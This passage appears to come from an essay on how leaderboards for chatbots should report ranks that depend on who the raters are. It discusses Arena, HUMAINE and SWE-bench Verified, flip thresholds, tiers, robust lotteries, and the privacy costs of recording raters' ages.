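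The software package *exr* computes a related measure by Devaux and Egami, which rates an experiment's robustness from 0 to 1. For comparison, it prints two general benchmarks, 0.14 for probability surveys and 0.57 for Mechanical Turk samples. In the package's example, the robustness is 0.35, which it classes as moderate, but this falls to 0 after allowing for sampling error. The effect was 1.95 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. These benchmarks come from social-science experiments, so they are a rough guide at best for votes on chatbots.

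Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) repeated 27 survey experiments with volunteers recruited online. The results closely matched the originals, which had used nationally representative samples. They attribute this to effects that varied little from person to person. This is less reassuring for models that are close together on a leaderboard, because even small differences between groups of raters can exceed the lead.

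As a rough guide, HUMAINE's 1% figure for the influence of demographics would put a typical group's margin about 10 percentage points from the average. Arena's top two models are seven rating points apart, which is equivalent to a margin of 2 percentage points. If Arena's voters consisted of two equal groups with margins of +12 and −8 on that pair, the models would swap places once the second group grew from 50% to just over 60% of voters. For a pair 70 rating points apart, the average margin is about 20 percentage points, so groups 10 points either side of it would favour the same model, and no change in their shares would alter the order.

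No one appears to have published how far the mix of raters must shift before a given pair of language models swaps places. Moondra and colleagues report how many votes in each language agree with the overall ranking, but those counts don't give the margin for any one pair. Petrova and colleagues publish some ranks by age group but no table of margins. In their estimates, younger and older Americans rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and Magistral Medium in opposite orders. The two should therefore swap places in the US at some age mix, but the ranks alone don't show how large a shift that would take.

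Anyone could estimate this threshold from HUMAINE's public votes, but direct comparisons between the two models alone would give an imprecise estimate. In the original data, about 24,000 comparisons covered 378 possible pairs, an average of 63 per pair, or 21 per pair in each age group. A margin based on 21 votes has a 95% interval of about ±43 points. Fitting scores within each age group also uses the votes on other models, which narrows the interval to about ±12 points. That is precise enough to detect a large disagreement between young and old raters, but for two models 2 points apart, the interval for the threshold would probably still range from zero shift to no swap under any mix of ages.

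## How to report a rank that depends on the raters

A leaderboard could print a flip threshold beside each rank, but readers also need to know whose votes produced the ranking and how much of it could be due to chance. Each format that leaderboards use or researchers have proposed gives part of this information.

| Format | What a reader learns | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Single rank | The order | The gaps between models, and the role of chance |
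| Score with an interval | The gaps, and the sampling error in each score | How many places that error could move a model |
| Rank interval | The places a model could plausibly hold | Which of those places are most likely |
| Probability of being best | How secure first place is | The order of the other models, and the size of the lead |
| Table of rank probabilities | How likely each model is to hold each place | The gaps in score |
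| Tiers | Which models the data can't clearly separate | Differences within a tier |
| Rankings by group | Where groups of raters disagree | How much of the disagreement is noise |

Except for rankings by group, these formats all describe whatever mix of raters the leaderboard used.

The probability of being best is easy to misread, because a low figure can mean either that a model is weak or that another model is just as good. Suppose a model has a 96% probability of being best and its maker adds a second, equally good version. Each version then has a probability of about 48%, although the first is no worse than before.

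### What Arena and HUMAINE display

Arena's text page of 22 November 2026 lists each model's rank, score and cost per task, but no interval. A fuller Arena table adds each score's uncertainty, the number of votes and the rank spread, which can change how a reader compares neighbouring models. For example, an OpenAI model in 23rd place and a Moonshot model in 24th both score 1485, but the OpenAI model has 43,925 votes and a rank spread of 13–34, while the Moonshot model has 3,995 votes and a spread of 9–50.

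When Arena introduced the spread, it called two models tied if their spreads overlap. This rule produces too many ties. The first-place model has a spread of 1–3 and the fourth-place model has 3–10, so the rule calls them tied because both could be third. But their score intervals, 1516–1536 and 1501–1513, don't overlap. The leader could fall to third if two rivals overtook it, and the fourth model could rise to third by passing the one above it, but neither change would make the two models equal. Arena's rule ties the leader with the next seven models, while comparing the score intervals directly ties it with only two.

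Arena also ranks models by type of prompt, including prompts from experts and prompts associated with particular occupations. These filters select prompts rather than raters, so a ranking for an occupation doesn't show how its members' votes compare with everyone else's.

HUMAINE displays more. According to Prolific's Hugging Face article, the main table has three figures for each model:

- its expected points from one comparison with every other model
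- its average rank across the statistical model's simulations, with an interval
- its probability of being best, the source of the 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A separate page covers the 22 demographic groups. It lists the groups that like each model most and least, the gap between them, and a consistency score from 0 to 100 calculated from the variance across groups.

The consistency score is relative, so the least variable model on the board gets 100 however much the groups disagree about it. The gap between a model's highest and lowest group scores also needs a baseline. If 22 groups were scored separately, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 100 points on the chess scale, though HUMAINE's partial pooling removes much of that. Reporting the gap that remains after shuffling the group labels would show readers how much of the observed gap is noise.

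Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that by June 2026 the board covered 51 models and sorted them into tiers. It also reports that DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher on average among American groups than among British ones, while the Claude Opus models rank higher among British groups by a similar amount.

*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) is a good example of how to word such results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra entered at 27th of 54 after about 1,100 comparisons. Bhatia advises readers to think of it as "somewhere in the twenties", since that many comparisons can place a model in a tier but can't determine its exact rank. Terra's average rank was 24 among American groups and 27 among British ones, but it ranked 14th for task performance and 29th for communication style, so for this model the question raters answered mattered more than their country.

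Prolific is also developing rankings for people who judge in different ways, such as those who choose a model that is better at everything and those who accept a trade-off. In the most compared pairs, a model's share of wins differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between these types. But Prolific works out the type from the vote itself, so readers can't know in advance which ranking applies to them, as they could with a ranking by age or country.

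### Tiers on SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish a standard report, RULER, beside the raw ranking. It contains scores corrected for luck, a table of rank probabilities, rank intervals and tiers. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, is an example of how these can be used together.

Two entries tie for first place, each with 79.2% of tasks solved. RULER lowers both scores by 0.9 percentage points, because a first-place score is usually partly due to good luck. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

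In RULER's random samples of tasks, the two leaders come first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third model 26.4%. The other entries share the remaining 14%.

The tiers come from the 80% rank intervals:

1. Start a tier with the top model and its interval.
2. Take the next model. If its interval includes any rank that all the models in the tier have in common, add it and keep only the ranks that are still common to all.
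3. If not, close the tier and start a new one with that model.

The top two models both have rank intervals of 1–6, the third has 1–7 and the fourth has 2–13, so all four intervals share ranks 2 to 6. The tier ends after 13 of the 173 models, and the intervals of all 13 include rank 6.

Three of the 13 models in the top tier account for 86% of the first places, but readers could easily take the tier to mean that any of the 13 might be the best. The tier's lower boundary is also sharper than the evidence supports. The 14th model misses the tier because its interval starts at 7 or worse, but it may be almost indistinguishable from the 13th. The top tier grows with the confidence level, to 15 models at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%, so a leaderboard that shows tiers needs to print the level beside them.

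RULER resamples tasks rather than raters. SWE-bench has no raters, because automatic tests decide whether the code works. Xu and colleagues also apply RULER to AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, where an AI judge assesses the answers. They keep the judge's verdicts fixed and note that variation between runs of the judge needs to be assessed separately.

A rank can look much less certain when the raters are resampled too. Suppose ten people all judge the same 500 pairs of answers from models A and B, and A wins 54% of the votes. The share of raters who choose A has a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs, and each person's overall share for A has a standard deviation of 10 points across people. Redrawing only the pairs gives A's share a standard error of 25/√500 = 1.1 points, so A comes first nearly every time. Redrawing the people as well adds 10/√10 = 3.2 points of error, and A comes first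 only about 88% of the time. The extra error shrinks as the number of people grows.

Raters on Arena bring their own questions, so resampling the raters also resamples the questions. A RULER-style report for Arena would need to change only in this respect.

### Predicting a rank for a new group

Neuhof and Benjamini propose a different kind of interval, which predicts a model's rank on a task that nobody has tested yet. An ordinary confidence interval for one task narrows as data accumulate. A prediction interval stays wide if a model's rank really does vary between tasks. With 39 tasks, one version works like this:

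1. Calculate a 95% interval for the model's rank on each task, using Holm's pairwise tests.
2. List the 39 best plausible ranks and the 39 worst plausible ranks.
3. Discard the most extreme value from each list. The prediction interval runs from the best remaining rank to the worst remaining rank.

This interval contains the model's true rank on a new task at least 85% of the time. The trimming can cause a miss up to 10% of the time, and errors in the intervals for single tasks can add up to another 5%. The argument requires all the tasks, including the new one, to be independent draws from the same source, so that the new task is no more likely than any of the 39 to be the extreme one.

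Replacing tasks with groups of raters would give results such as "this model will probably rank between 3rd and 9th with your employees", but the guarantee would rarely hold. The chance of a miss from trimming can't be set below 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of groups. For three age bands that minimum is 50%, so even an interval covering all three bands' results would have a guaranteed coverage of only 45%.

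HUMAINE's 22 groups would allow about 86% if they were independent draws, but they aren't, because Prolific chose them and the same person can count in several. There is also no fourth age band whose ranking anyone needs to predict.

The method could work for schools. A researcher might choose 39 at random from a national list, collect enough votes in each to rank the models, and predict the ranking at another school on the list. The prediction wouldn't extend to schools in another country or to the students' parents.

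### Replacing the single ranking

Some researchers would drop the single ranking. Khalaf and colleagues argue that a Bradley–Terry score forces preferences onto a single scale when they may not fit one. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, any ranking contradicts at least one of those majorities.

Khalaf and colleagues start from the maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory. It gives each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins, each gets a third. Adding an exact copy of a model can change a Bradley–Terry ranking, but in a maximal lottery it only splits that model's share.

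A maximal lottery can be even more sensitive than a ranking to the mix of raters. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two language groups that have the following preferences.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 80–20 |
| B against C | 80–20 | 80–20 |
| A against C | 80–20 | 20–80 |

When English speakers make up 51% of the raters, A narrowly beats C, and the lottery always picks A. When they make up 49%, the lottery gives A and C a chance of just under half each and B a chance of about 1%, even though both groups prefer B to C by 80 to 20. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry order is A, B, C in both cases.

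Their solution is a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in the group where that rate is lowest. In this example it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and wins at least 40% of comparisons in both groups against any rival. Always picking A would win only 20% of comparisons against C among Spanish speakers. Changing the two groups' shares of the raters doesn't affect the robust lottery, but splitting the raters into different groups could. When Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes into four language groups, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

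Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings instead of a single global one. A ranking "covers" a vote if it predicts the result closely enough, and they build the portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings cover more than 96% of Arena's votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. They also report a portfolio of six language models that covers twice as many votes as the global top six.

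The 96% figure overstates how well the five rankings predict votes. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicted it, so the best ranking is chosen after the vote is known. Two rankings in opposite orders, each with large gaps between models, would cover every clear vote without helping to predict which model a rater will prefer. A fairer test would assign each rater a ranking in advance, for instance by language, and then check it on new votes.

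Both proposals are hard to use for the many readers who need a single ranking. A hospital that wants to approve one chatbot can't easily use a lottery over four. A developer needs to know whether a new version is better than the last, but a model that climbs from 40th to 20th may have a lottery share of zero at both ranks. Lotteries and portfolios suit a service that already offers several models and can send different requests to different ones.

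The objection is sound, but it supports a ranking for each purpose rather than a single ranking for everybody. A leaderboard could publish a default ranking for a stated target population and mark the models that come first in at least one group. Arena's text page already does something similar for price. Beside the ranking, it lists ten models with the best scores for their cost.

### A sample entry

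The entry below is for an invented model, Heron 2, on an invented board of 12 models. The board's raters and target population have the same age mixes as in the earlier weighting example.

| Item | Entry for Heron 2 | Requires raters' ages? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater source | 24,000 US adults from a paid online panel, one vote each, on questions of their choice | No |
| Target population | All US adults, matched on age | No |
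| Unweighted rank | 3rd | No |
| Weighted rank | 5th | Yes |
| 95% interval for the weighted rank | 3–7 | Yes |
| Effective sample size | About 2,000, from 4,000 people who compared it | Yes |
| Range across age groups | 3rd (under 35) to 6th (55 and over) | Yes |
| Flip threshold against the model in 6th place | 14 points, from under 35 to 55 and over (95% interval: 0 to no flip) | Yes |

Heron drops two places after weighting because young adults like it and the panel has too many of them.

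The threshold comes from the differences between age groups. Heron leads the sixth-placed model by 35 rating points among the youngest raters and by 10 in the middle band, but trails by 15 among the oldest. With the census mix its lead is 7 points, so the two models would be level if 14% of the population moved from the youngest band to the oldest. Sampling error on that lead is about 22 points either way, so the other model could already be ahead. Thresholds are more useful for models that are further apart, so a site could let readers choose any pair.

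A site that collects anonymous votes could fill in only the rater source, the unweighted rank and an interval for that rank, and it would need some way to recognise repeat voters to calculate the interval. It could name a target population but couldn't weight its votes to match. It should leave the other items blank and say why, since readers might otherwise take a missing flip threshold as a sign that the rank is stable.

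### The privacy cost of filling in the rest

Asking raters about themselves puts their privacy at risk. European and British law treats ethnicity and political opinions as specially protected data, and many people tell chatbots about their health. Publishing a conversation with the rater's age, ethnicity and party could identify the rater even without a name. Prolific says it doesn't release HUMAINE's conversations because it wants to stop developers training models on them, but this also protects the participants.

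Age is the best trait to start with because it has the strongest evidence of affecting rankings, and three broad age bands reveal little about any one person. A site could publish totals for each band and keep individual answers private. It would still have to assume that people answer honestly and that people who decline to say their age vote like those who answer.

A large site wouldn't have to ask every voter's age. If Arena had asked one voter in 20, and those voters were typical and evenly spread across three age bands, an average model would now have about 720 votes from each band. That would give a margin of error of about 25 rating points, which is enough to find a model that only young people like but not to rank the top ten within each age band.

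Randomised answers offer more protection. The site's software could record each rater's true age band half the time and a random band otherwise, so no single record would reliably reveal anyone's age. With three equal bands, this halves the apparent differences between groups. The site can correct this by doubling them, but that also doubles the error, so it needs four times as many votes for the same precision. Arena could collect that many votes for its most heavily tested models, but a panel of 24,000 people could not.
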